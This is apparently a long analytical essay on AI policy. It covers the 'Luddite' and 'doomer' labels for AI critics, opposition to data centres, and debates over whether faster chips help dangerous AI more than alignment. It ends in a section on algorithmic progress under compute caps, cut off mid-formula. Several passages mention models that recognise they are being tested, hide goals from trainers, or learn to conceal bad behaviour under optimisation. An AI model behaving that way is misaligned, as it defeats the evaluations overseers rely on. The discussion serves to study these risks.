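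Bolton (2016) reported in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* on 19 January that the AI alarmists had won with 27 per cent of the vote. That was well above the 10 per cent each nominee would have got from an even split, but nearly three-quarters of the voters chose another nominee. In ITIF's announcement of the result, Atkinson partly withdrew the label: "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not." But he said Musk and Hawking had "given aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse, and that doomsday talk would frighten policymakers and the public out of supporting AI research.

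Atkinson's fear about funding has not come true. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, now describes AI development as a multi-trillion-dollar investment. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), he says he wants most of it to stop.

### From doomers to data centres

The public launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 made AI a political subject, and the accusations became more political. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which treats fear of AI as another moral panic about a new technology. He divided the people asking for regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit from the rules.

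David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, focused more on money. He blamed public hostility on a billion-dollar campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Two months later, he said that America could lose the AI race because of "pessimism" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

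"Doomer" now seems to be the usual insult for people who fear extinction, while "Luddite" more often goes to people who oppose data centres. Harsanyi's *Washington Examiner* column *Luddites are winning the data center debate* (2026) described the effective opponents as "the same Luddites who've spread environmental apocalypticism to stop modernization projects". The commentator John Aziz wrote several posts defending data centres before he concluded that "a new Luddite movement" was brewing. His *on the new luddism* compares it directly with the old one. On 31 August 2026 Trump posted that communities opposing data centres wanted to fall behind and be poor. *Why Is the AI-Era "Luddite Movement" Happening in America?* (Zhou, 2026) discussed that post and used the name more neutrally, for a protest that draws people from both left and right.

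Bolt (2026), in *‘First They Killed Our Timber Mills’*, reported that Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana compared the campaign against data centres with the loss of his state's timber mills, and warned that the campaign threatened jobs and American leadership in technology. Sheehy defended data centres by citing the loss of a local trade, which had been the Luddites' own grievance.

Opponents of data centres overlap only partly with people who fear extinction from AI. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, call many local objections legitimate, such as the objection that data centres use scarce land during a housing shortage. But they worry that the fight over buildings hides a bigger problem, the growing power of AI companies. Krueger reads the local votes of November 2026 as a demand to pause AI. A poll in Giella (2026), *Bernie Sanders Declares National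 Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, gives him some support, since about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The poll does not show how many people voted against a data centre for that reason, and someone worried about an electricity bill would have voted the same way.

Some critics of AI have embraced the name. Salon's *It's time to reclaim the Luddite* (2026) argues for this in its title. In *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today*, Bowman (2026) reminded public-radio listeners that the word had not always been an insult for technophobes. The article included a photograph of a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters calling for a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, has neither accepted the name nor done much to dispute it. In a December 2026 Senate speech,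 he said he knew some people would call him "an alarmist and anti-innovation, anti-progress". He granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he "would rather be safe than sorry".

### Whether they oppose a machine

Calling someone a Luddite for wanting to restrict AI chips implies that they oppose a machine, that they do so out of fear, ignorance or self-interest, and that they will turn out to be wrong because people who resisted machines in the past were wrong. Any of these three claims can be true without the others.

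Krueger's proposal is a good test of the description because it is only about chips. He and 26 co-authors want manufacturers to stop making chips that can train AI models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which could only run approved models. People could still use AI, but nobody could use the new chips to build a more capable model. Krueger thinks a moratorium on data centres would not be enough, because the chips are what matter.

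Krueger's plan resembles the selective machine breaking in Lancashire, since he would spare one kind of chip and stop another. But most people who say "Luddite" mean someone hostile to technology in general, which poorly describes someone who proposes designing and manufacturing a new kind of processor. The plan is closer to what Kurzweil accepted in 2000, because a chip that runs only approved models works much like a molecular machine that must get its instructions from a central server.

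Defenders of AI can fairly reply that the plan is less modest than it sounds. Kurzweil's rule would have disrupted almost nothing in 2000, because nobody had built the machines it banned, whereas Krueger wants an immediate and indefinite moratorium on the main work of a huge industry. But even that moratorium would leave most technology alone. The popular sense of "Luddite" would suit someone who wanted to end all chip research for good.

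The grievances have less in common. Framework knitters complained of harm that they had already suffered and that others were profiting from, so a hosier could settle the matter by paying the old rate. People who fear AI worry about extinction, which may never happen, would profit nobody, and could not be settled by an employer paying higher wages. The knitters had much better evidence for their complaint than people who fear extinction have for theirs, but much less at stake.

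The anger about AI and work is more like that of the Luddites in 1811. The blog post *It's going to get ugly on the AI front* (2026) attributes this anger to companies that cite AI when they fire tens of thousands of people, models trained on artists' work without consent, and data centres that raise electricity bills and bring few jobs. The post dismisses the extinction fears of "the Less Wrong crowd", meaning the web forum where people worked out many of the arguments about AI risk. Other people on the left take both dangers seriously. Leigh Phillips, in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), wants to confront AI with both unions and state regulation.

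Their methods also differ, though less than it first appears. Krueger and Bernie Sanders are asking Congress for a law, and opponents of data centres have put their demands on the ballot. Workers in the Luddites' trades had also tried legal means first. The present dispute has also involved some violence. The blog post refers to anti-AI violence in the spring of 2026, and Zhou reports death threats against officials and lawmakers in the fight over data centres. It would be unfair to blame everyone who wants slower chips for this, just as it was unfair to blame every knitter for Horsfall's murder.

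Any law also ultimately depends on force. In his 2023 article in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That would be machine breaking on a far larger scale than the Luddites', but carried out by the state.

### Fear, ignorance and self-interest

Ignorance is the least plausible of the three motives when the label is applied to an AI researcher. Joy helped design the processors he worried about, Musk helped found OpenAI, and Krueger studies AI for a living. Their knowledge rules out the idea that they fear AI because they do not understand computers, but it does not prove them right, since Kurzweil knew as much as Joy and came to a different conclusion.

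The charge has more force against some popular complaints. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argues that people greatly overestimate the environmental damage data centres do, and that firms which hired too many people during the pandemic have blamed AI for layoffs it did not cause. Both points may well be right and are good reasons to correct mistaken voters, but they have no bearing on whether a future model could escape human control.

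People who want to slow AI are afraid of it. Whether that counts against them depends on how dangerous AI is, which is what's in dispute. Critics who call the fear irrational have to show that the danger is small, and if they can do that, they don't need the word "Luddite".

The Luddites acted out of self-interest, and they had every right to. Self-interest is an odd charge against people who fear extinction, because everybody has an interest in not dying. Critics on almost every side therefore point to a less obvious motive. Sacks points to the people who fund the warnings. From the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending money so quickly. Others on the left speak of "criti-hype", the idea that talk of AI destroying the world is free advertising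 for its power. Phillips rejects this as a reason to ignore the danger. The journalist Brian Merchant makes the charge against the industry instead, writing in *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses* (2026) that the backlash is hard to understand "if your salary depends on your not understanding it".

Motives matter when a claim rests only on someone's word. If a company says its unreleased model is too dangerous to sell, or perfectly safe, it makes sense to ask what the company gains by saying so. Motives matter much less when anyone can check the argument. Krueger and his co-authors have published their plan, so a chip engineer can look for faults in it without knowing who paid for the work.

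### Whether past resisters were wrong

The prediction from history is the most serious of the three claims. People have forecast disaster from many new technologies. Most of the forecasts failed, and the technologies usually left people richer and healthier, so it is reasonable to be sceptical of the next forecast at first. But even if 99 out of every 100 such alarms had been false, the next one would still have a 1 per cent chance of being right, and regulators would ground an airliner over a much smaller risk. More's warning about Pascal's wager applies to reasoning that would justify almost any precaution against an extremely improbable danger, and a 1 per cent chance is not that small. A restriction would still have to reduce the danger by enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

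The record of past resistance to technology is also hard to judge, because people remember resisters as Luddites mainly when the resisters were wrong. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, and they later phased out most of them. Because hardly anybody regrets either decision, people rarely call them Luddite, but a fair count of past resistance would have to include both.

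Joy's favourite precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, which led to an international ban in 1972. Few people now think the decision was a mistake, but it was only a partial success, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years. Joy himself acknowledged that biological weapons were mostly military, whereas the technologies he feared had huge commercial markets. This difference is even greater for AI chips.

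Other restraints look worse in hindsight. Joy thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if scientists developed it with care. Children who lack vitamin A can go blind or die, but no country approved the rice for commercial planting until the Philippines did in 2021. Technical problems, regulation and campaigns against the rice had all delayed it.

Both sides of the argument cite nuclear power. Brown and Duguid rightly used it to show that society can rein in a technology. The DeepLearning.AI article uses it to show that doing so can be a deadly mistake, arguing that exaggerated fear held back nuclear plants and led to millions of premature deaths. High building costs also held nuclear power back, so the size of that toll is debatable, but countries that kept burning coal certainly had dirtier air as a result.

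Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants to race China but also to regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, according to Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*. Aeroplanes are an encouraging case because regulators must approve each new type before it carries passengers, and flying has become both very safe and very common. But much of that safety came from investigating crashes, and nobody would be left to investigate a disaster that killed everyone.

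Warnings also change what happens. Brown and Duguid argued that Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells helped to prevent the futures they predicted, because people who hear an alarm can act on it. Malthus is a doubtful example, since farming improved for many reasons that had little to do with him. The Y2K bug, a fault in how old software stored dates, is a better one, because programmers spent years fixing it and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. It would be a mistake to count Y2K as a false alarm and ignore the next warning because of it.

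No technology has killed everyone, but the historical record would look reassuring about extinction whatever the risk had been, because only survivors can consult it. Nobody has yet built a machine more capable than people in every field, so past technologies are not very close comparisons.

The physicists who built the atomic bomb dealt with a similar fear in a better way, by calculating the risk. Joy recounts that Edward Teller's calculations suggested a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and the test went ahead. The physicists learned that the fear was mistaken by working on the problem. Pointing out that earlier prophets of doom had been wrong would have told them nothing. Nobody has an equivalent calculation of the risk from AI.

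"Luddite", in its original Nottingham sense, is a fair word for opponents of data centres who want a say over their land, their bills and their jobs. In its popular sense, it is also fair for someone who would halt all computing permanently, however safe it became. But people who use it against a proposal like Krueger's are using a label in place of an argument about whether stopping the production of training chips would make a catastrophe less likely.

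## Whether faster hardware helps dangerous AI more than it helps alignment

One of the oldest arguments for slower computers is that faster hardware helps people build a dangerous AI sooner but does not help them make it safe. With enough computing power, people can build a powerful AI that they hardly understand. Making it safe requires understanding, which, on this view, more computing power cannot provide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called in 2023 for the shutdown of all large computing clusters, made this argument 15 years earlier in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008).

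### Brute force and understanding

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small research group in California. He used the term "Friendly AI" for roughly what researchers now call aligned AI.

1. Computing power can make up for ignorance. Natural selection is the extreme case. It produced human intelligence with no understanding at all, through random mutation on a colossal scale.
2. As hardware improves, the level of understanding at which somebody can build an AI therefore falls.
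3. Safety does not get easier in the same way. Yudkowsky saw "no obvious reason" why more computing power would help to make an AI Friendly. It lets people combine "poorly understood techniques that work", and a builder who does not understand a technique cannot know what the resulting machine will want.
4. Failing to build AI at all is harmless. The unacceptable outcome is to succeed at AI and fail at Friendliness, which is just what cheap computing makes easier.

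Yudkowsky concluded that any technology that increases computing power is "a net negative". He also joked about Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months to two years. In his version, the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point in that time.

The third step is the least secure, since seeing no obvious reason for something is weaker than having a reason against it. Yudkowsky was confident in it because he expected an AI to go from harmless to overwhelming in one sharp jump, so that somebody would have to get Friendliness right on the first try. More computing makes trial and error easier, but that doesn't help if the first error is fatal. People who expect AI to improve gradually have less reason to accept this step, and Yudkowsky granted that without sharp jumps a less demanding strategy might be enough.

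Later developments strongly support the first two steps. Writing the chapter in 2007, Yudkowsky complained that neural networks were opaque and that their inventors had not been thinking about safety. He feared a stock of mature, powerful techniques that could be combined to build an AI but not a Friendly one. Companies have since built their models by training neural networks with enormous amounts of compute, and they still cannot reliably read a model's goals from its weights. Yudkowsky was less accurate about how much hardware would matter. He called the idea that large computers are what makes AI possible "an extremely questionable assumption", and pointed out that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains.

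He did not ask for a restriction. "Yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop", he wrote, and he expected AI researchers to strongly oppose any such rule. Processors were already in watches and dishwashers. He compared the situation to a world in which enriched uranium had powered cars and ships before anybody thought of a chain reaction. But he said he would not put much effort into opposing a limit on supercomputers, because he did not expect the people working on Friendly AI to need them.

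If safety research needs no large computers, a restriction on computing power gives it more time without slowing it. Yudkowsky's premises therefore favoured a restriction if anyone could make one work. By 2023 a restriction had become easier to enforce, because training the most capable AI required data centres full of scarce chips.

### Changing the order of inventions

The argument rests on differential technological development, the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with AI more capable than people. A related version, which covers knowledge as well as devices, holds that progress on the philosophy and science of AI safety should outpace progress on AI capabilities.

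If nobody intervenes, technologies often arrive in a bad order, because attack tends to take less sophistication than defence. In his chapter, Yudkowsky gives the examples of guns, which came centuries before bulletproof vests, and smallpox, which armies used as a weapon before there was a vaccine. He wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology because it would help people to cope with molecular machines, whereas molecular machines would mainly provide huge computers and so make an unfriendly AI easier to build.

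Yudkowsky thought it much easier to change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up a good one than by slowing down a dangerous one. Speeding up a technology needs only enough talent, will and money in one place. Slowing one down takes a majority of legislators, voters or countries, and usually decades of campaigning. Stopping one altogether tends to require everyone's cooperation, which he considered impossible. He thought raising $100 million was hard but vastly easier than changing world politics.

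The best argument for working on alignment theory rather than restricting hardware is that a small group can do more by helping alignment than by lobbying against chips. This argument doesn't assume that faster computers are harmless. It is weaker now that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on advancing AI. A sum that might have changed whether alignment or dangerous AI came first in 2008 would do little to change that today, although it would still fund a lot of mathematical research.

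Sotala and Yampolskiy raise a more basic problem: people often don't know what to speed up and what to slow down. Better communication networks might make a hostile AI more dangerous by giving it more machines to reach. Or the world may already be so connected that better networks would mainly make it more resilient. Even people who agree that cheap hardware is dangerous can draw opposite conclusions about what to do. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued for developing advanced AI early, while computers were still primitive enough to keep its progress slow and gradual. Their reasoning implies that if hardware progress can't be delayed, AI software should be developed faster.

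### Bostrom's case and two objections to it

Bostrom discussed the question more fully in *Superintelligence* (2014) and concluded that faster hardware is probably bad. An online reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 27*, lists his reasons. More hardware brings machine intelligence sooner and lets people build it with less understanding, as Yudkowsky had said. Bostrom added that cheap hardware helps small projects compete, and he thought small projects were less likely to care about safety. More hardware also makes it harder to limit how much computing power an AI can get, and may make the transition to machine intelligence too fast for anyone to respond.

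He saw some arguments for faster hardware. A very fast transition could leave one power in charge of the world, which he thought might prevent a destructive contest between several. Faster computers had also made the internet possible, and people had used it to work out many of the ideas in his book. But he thought computers were already good enough for people to communicate and deliberate. His conclusion also depends on giving full weight to future generations, since people who count only those now alive have more reason to want faster progress.

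His point about small projects has been only partly right so far. Leading models have become so expensive to train that a few very rich companies make nearly all of them. But cheaper chips do let smaller groups reproduce earlier leading models, and some of those groups release the weights publicly.

The summary also records two objections from Kenzi Amodei, one of which concerns the risk of waiting. Bostrom thought that remaining in a world without advanced AI was much less dangerous than the transition to one with it. Amodei questioned this with an argument from astronomy. There are about 10²² detectable stars, and nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation near any of them. Some step between a lifeless star and a civilisation that spreads through space, known as the Great Filter, must therefore be extraordinarily hard to pass. If that step lies in humanity's future, something usually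 destroys civilisations at about this stage. Runaway AI is an unlikely cause, because it would itself spread through space and be just as visible. Other dangers, including ones nobody has thought of, would then deserve more weight, and a slowdown would leave people exposed to them for longer.

The argument is ingenious but a weak guide to chip policy. The hard step may be far in the past, for example at the origin of life. A participant in the reading group also pointed out that an AI could destroy a civilisation without then spreading across the universe. And if the danger ahead is unknown, nobody can say whether faster computers would protect people from it or cause it.

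Amodei's other objection is better. People in the 1800s probably thought they had enough machines, and people in the 1960s probably thought they had enough computing, but they would have been wrong because the most valuable uses had not yet appeared. Bostrom's judgement that computers were good enough had the same weakness, since much of today's alignment research consists of experiments that no computer of 2014 could have run at a reasonable price. However, those experiments mostly study large language models, and neither the models nor the worries about them would exist without the faster chips.

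### Why the early writers mostly left hardware alone

In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (Berglas, 2008), Anthony Berglas concluded from this asymmetry that there should be a moratorium on faster computers: "Just make it illegal to build the chips". He thought nobody could stop programming knowledge from spreading, and that once AI was close, a small team of clever programmers anywhere could complete it. He thought chips were easier to control because making them took large teams, very pure silicon and extremely precise machinery. Nuclear weapons offered a precedent, since a bomb is fairly easy to make for anyone who has the plutonium, and governments have kept most people from making bombs by controlling the fuel.

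Berglas believed the matter was urgent. Software that understood speech almost as well as a person ran on an ordinary desktop computer, and he crudely estimated that the corresponding parts of the brain took up at least 0.01 per cent of its volume. A machine 10,000 times as powerful as a desktop might then match a whole brain. He also estimated that the genetic difference in intelligence between chimpanzees and people might amount to only 0.01 megabytes of information, about as much as a few pages of text. If so, a few insights might be enough to solve AI quite suddenly. Both calculations are very rough, since a gene is not equivalent to a line of code and similar performance at one task is weak evidence about other tasks.

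Berglas ideally wanted to destroy existing computers, because they might already be too powerful, and go back to processors running at 10 megahertz, about the speed of a 1990 desktop. He thought this would be enough for nearly everything useful except video games with "very sexy graphics". This was the early proposal closest to the popular meaning of "Luddite", since it would have taken away most of modern computing. Video game hardware did later help advance AI. In 2012, researchers used two graphics cards made for gamers to train AlexNet, a neural network that convinced many others in the field that neural networks worked.

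Berglas thought Friendly AI was probably wishful thinking, because evolution would favour whichever AI was best at domination. But he saw no conflict between Friendly AI research and his moratorium. He wrote that limiting hardware would not prevent anyone from doing the research, and that it "just gives us more time". The moratorium might delay disaster by a few decades or centuries.

Berglas later changed his mind. Sotala and Yampolskiy report in a footnote, citing a personal communication, that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent advanced AI. They do not give his reasons. His reversal is weaker evidence against restricting compute in general than people sometimes take it to be. Nothing in the footnote suggests that he had come to think faster hardware was safe, and his original plan, which covered every processor in the world, was much harder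 to carry out than a limit on AI chips.

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the writer Gwern Branwen concluded that governments could slow the improvement of chips, because so few factories make the advanced ones. He gave little weight to Moore's law having held for 60 years, since nobody had seriously tried to stop it in that time. Governments had subsidised chip research heavily, and no major war had struck the countries that make chips. But he warned that this would raise the price of computing for poor countries and delay economic growth, and wrote that "Poverty kills". He thought anyone who wanted to impose a slowdown would need a very solid case, which he said he "cannot make nor will make here".

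He also noticed that slower hardware would affect which kind of AI came first. One kind would be a detailed copy of a human brain, and estimates of the computing power it would need ran from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations a second. The other would be written from scratch, and might need much less if someone found efficient methods. Slower hardware would therefore favour the AI written from scratch. Whether that is good depends on which kind is more dangerous, and opinions differed. The consideration matters much less now because developers have taken a route that fits neither description well. They train networks that are not copies of anybody's brain, and they rely on huge amounts of computing power as well as clever methods.

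Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) set out the Singularity Institute's position in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" that would require new insight, not just faster chips. They answered Bill Joy's call for restrictions by arguing that AI's benefits, and the advantage it would give over competitors, would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. The institute would therefore concentrate on Friendly AI.

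Their work needed hardly any computing and could be done with pencil and paper. One topic was how an AI that rewrites its own code could keep its goals. Gandhi does not want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that would make him want to. Similarly, an AI that truly preferred to be Friendly should refuse a change that would make it unfriendly, provided it could predict what the change would do. Specifying such a preference is difficult because human values are too complicated to write down as a short list.

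The claim that AI was mainly a software problem now looks wrong. The best graphics chips of 2008 did about a trillion operations a second. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have required roughly 150 million of those chips running for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Better methods might have cut that number greatly, but the institute was wrong to set hardware aside. If chips had stopped improving in 2008, the AI of 2026 would probably not exist. This supports Berglas's choice of what to restrict, though not necessarily his plan for restricting it.

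The theory-first approach also has a disappointing record. In January 2024 the institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced that it was putting policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It had done more than any other group to promote theory, but had moved towards restriction. It had never had more than a few dozen researchers, so their failure does not show that theory is hopeless, but it is a reason to doubt that more time would be enough.

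### Funding the good kind of AI

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, opposed restricting computing power for a different reason. In *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010), he argued that military power depends on computing power, so a country that gave up AI research would be "empowering the worst nations on earth". If the United States stopped, hostile governments would have more reason to continue. He thought a worldwide agreement would face the same problems as nuclear disarmament and be even harder to verify, because a bomb programme needs large facilities, whereas people can do AI research in garages, which inspectors could not all monitor.

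Instead he wanted the government to pay for Friendly AI. He thought officials did not know enough to regulate it or to define the goal clearly enough to offer a prize, but they could fund it the way the US government funds medical research, with panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists choosing among proposals. He wanted the programme to begin small and grow if it produced results. If Friendly AI kept a lead in computing power, it might help to deal with the dangers of other kinds of AI.

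His point about rivals is still serious, and it applies to any restriction that only one country adopts. The argument that someone could develop AI in a garage is now much weaker, at least for the most capable models. A training run that takes 100,000 chips and a power station's worth of electricity is hard to hide, and no college could pay for it.

McGinnis was also optimistic about the technical problem. He thought the real danger was that an AI would be indifferent to people, and that indifference is "much more easily cured" than malice because programmers can tell an AI to give weight to human values. Developers today do not program values into a model this way. His grants would have funded projects that advanced AI and added safeguards at the same time, so they might have brought forward both the safeguards and the danger. A programme meant to get safeguards in place before dangerous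 AI arrives would have to fund safeguards without funding faster AI, and the two are often hard to separate.

Sotala and Yampolskiy judged restriction most harshly. They discussed Berglas and Branwen under the heading "Restrict hardware", as a form of relinquishing technology altogether, and they did not consider relinquishment viable. They knew of no general-purpose technology that people had given up for good and saw no theoretical reason to expect a first case. But they supported regulation, because they thought a race to build advanced AI was among the worst possible outcomes. Most supporters of a compute restriction also need much less than permanent relinquishment. A restriction meant to give alignment time to catch up only has to last until alignment has caught up.

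### Alignment research that needs chips

Alignment research in 2008 was mostly philosophy and mathematics, because there was little else to work on, but much of it is now experimental. Researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and see whether colleagues can find it, search a network for patterns of activity that correspond to ideas, or use one model to check another's work. Yudkowsky's third step, that computing power does nothing for safety, therefore needs checking against how much computing power these experiments use.

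Some useful alignment work has needed little compute. For InstructGPT, described in 2022, OpenAI had people rank a language model's answers, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the model to give the kind they preferred. For the largest version, this took less than 2 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3, the model it started from. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Other work has needed much more compute. Gemma Scope, a set of tools that Google DeepMind released in 2024 for examining what happens inside its Gemma 2 models, took about 15 per cent as much compute as training the version of Gemma 2 with nine billion weights.

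InstructGPT also shows how hard it is to separate alignment from capability. Its method made models do what users asked, which is alignment in a modest sense, and this made them far easier to sell. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT, whose success drew enormous investment into building more capable models. Giving chips to alignment research in the hope of solving alignment before dangerous AI arrives could therefore also make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

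The strongest reason for using large models in alignment research is that some failures may not exist in small ones. A model has to be fairly capable before it can notice that someone is testing it or hide a goal from its trainers. Researchers with only weak models would have to guess what such behaviour looks like, and their theories could miss the real problem. This is a good argument for having some powerful models to study, but a much weaker one for building a more powerful model every few months, because researchers are nowhere near finished studying the models they already have.

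AI systems can now do some alignment research themselves, which is the most direct challenge to Yudkowsky's third step. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents worked on ten failures in small models with openly available weights. The failures included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. A company can run more agents by buying more chips, so it can use additional compute to make progress on alignment.

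It worked on failures that researchers could already define and measure. An agent with a score to improve can try one method after another and keep whatever works, much as Yudkowsky described people building AI by brute force. People most fear a capable model that behaves well in every test because it recognises that it is being tested. An agent that improves such a model's score might remove the bad behaviour or only teach the model to hide it better, and the score would be the same either way.

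Choosing which problems to work on seems to be harder for AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this kind of judgement by giving models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent by chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test on three newer models in November. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

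With only 92 pairs, chance alone would often move a score by five points and sometimes by ten, so 60 per cent is weak evidence of judgement, and a score slightly below 50 is little cause for concern. Experts also disagree about which research is promising. Still, newer models showed no sign of improvement here, although they had made large advances elsewhere. For now, more compute seems to allow more attempts at well-defined alignment problems but add little insight into which problems matter. Yudkowsky's third step is false as he stated it, but the weaker claim that compute helps alignment less than it helps capability is still defensible.

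### What happens when compute doubles

Even if more compute helps alignment research a good deal, it also shortens the time that research has to succeed. Suppose that at today's level of compute, AI will become dangerous in ten years and alignment will be ready in eight. If doubling compute cuts the ten years to five, alignment research must go more than 1.6 times as fast to be ready before AI becomes dangerous. To keep its two-year lead, it must finish in three years, which means going about 2.7 times as fast.

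The general condition is simple. Write *g* for the factor by which extra compute speeds up capability, *h* for the factor by which it speeds up alignment, and *T* for the time each would have taken without it. Alignment still arrives first if

*h* / *g* > *T*(alignment) / *T*(capability)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.8, so alignment does not need to speed up quite as much as capability. If alignment needed 15 years instead of eight, the right-hand side would be 1.5. Alignment would then have to triple its speed if capability doubled its own.

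How much faster hardware speeds up alignment or dangerous AI depends on how much of the work is computing. Suppose that four of alignment's eight years are spent thinking, which extra chips don't speed up, and the other four running experiments, which take half as long when compute doubles. Doubling compute then shortens alignment to six years. The table gives alignment's lead over dangerous AI for three guesses about how much of capability's ten years is computing, and also for a restriction that halves compute.

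| Capability's ten years | Lead today | Lead if compute doubles | Lead if compute halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing | 2 years | 1 year too late | 8 years |
| 6 thinking, 4 computing | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 8 thinking, 2 computing | 2 years | 3 years | No lead |

In this simple model, doubling compute helps only if the remaining alignment work needs more years of computing than the remaining capability work, regardless of which uses more chips. A restriction gives alignment researchers a lot of time if capability progress depends mainly on bigger training runs. If progress depends mainly on new ideas, a restriction does little to delay dangerous AI and may hold back the experiments that would have made AI safe.

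The first row was probably the closest to the truth for most of the past decade, when training compute grew fivefold a year and capability followed. The faster progress of 2026 makes it less certain. The model also treats thinking and computing as separate, a distinction that is less clear when AI systems do the research, because their thinking runs on chips. If these systems become good at alignment theory, more of the remaining alignment work will depend on computing, and a restriction would slow it more. But the same systems can also work on capability, where success is usually easier to measure.

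### Who gets the chips

The example assumes that alignment research receives its share of any new compute, but companies do not have to give it that share. Outsiders know little about how much compute the leading companies devote to safety. Epoch AI's estimate of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 does not separate safety from other research.

In the best-known promise of compute for alignment, OpenAI pledged in July 2023 to give a new team called Superalignment 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use vast amounts of compute to run many of them. This plan depended on Yudkowsky's third step being wrong. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for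 compute", and *Fortune* reported that it had never received anything close to the promised amount. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised compute would have been only 4 per cent of the company's total once that total had grown fivefold.

If alignment research gets only a small share of existing chips, the argument that it needs the world to keep making more is weaker. Suppose a company has 100 chips and gives five to alignment. If it doubles its stock and keeps the same proportions, alignment gets ten chips and capability gets 190. The company could also give alignment ten chips by moving five from capability, which would still have 90. While alignment's share is this small, a company that wants to run more alignment experiments can do so without more compute. Someone who opposes a restriction for the sake of alignment research should want that share to rise first.

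Restricting computing power would not by itself raise the share that goes to alignment research. A company with half as many chips could keep its alignment team's computing power the same by doubling the team's share, but it would be under pressure to cut that share, since safety experiments bring in less money than the next product. Supporters of a restriction who want to help alignment would therefore have to reserve some computing power for alignment research.

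The effect on alignment research also depends on the kind of restriction. David Krueger's inference-only chips could run approved models but not train any, so researchers who wanted to retrain a model to study its flaws would need an exemption or older chips. A cap on the size of a single training run would do much less harm, because retraining or examining an existing model usually takes a small fraction of the compute used to build it. A laboratory could run hundreds of such experiments without coming near Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

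## Whether better algorithms cancel out a limit on compute

Under a cap on computing power, developers could still find better methods and data. If they did so fast enough, the cap would soon do little to limit AI capabilities.

Effective compute can be written as a product:

*E* = *C* × *A*

Here *C* is physical compute in FLOP. *A* is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods and data have reduced the compute needed for a given ability since some starting year. If methods become three times as efficient, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP achieves what used to take 3 × 10²⁶.

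Suppose *C* grows fivefold a year, as it has for frontier models since 2020, and *A* grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. If a cap stops *C* from growing, effective compute still grows threefold a year, so it doubles about 40 per cent as often as before. If *A* grows tenfold a year instead, effective compute doubles about 60 per cent as often with the cap as without it. A cap therefore slows AI progress even if algorithms improve freely, but does not stop it.

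A cap meant to keep a particular ability out of reach has to fall as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for that ability halves every eight months, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to one eighth of that, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, after two years to have the same effect.

### How fast methods improve

The eight-month figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who studied about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a standard formula for a model's loss:

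loss = *L*₀ + *a* / *N*^α + *b* / *D*^β

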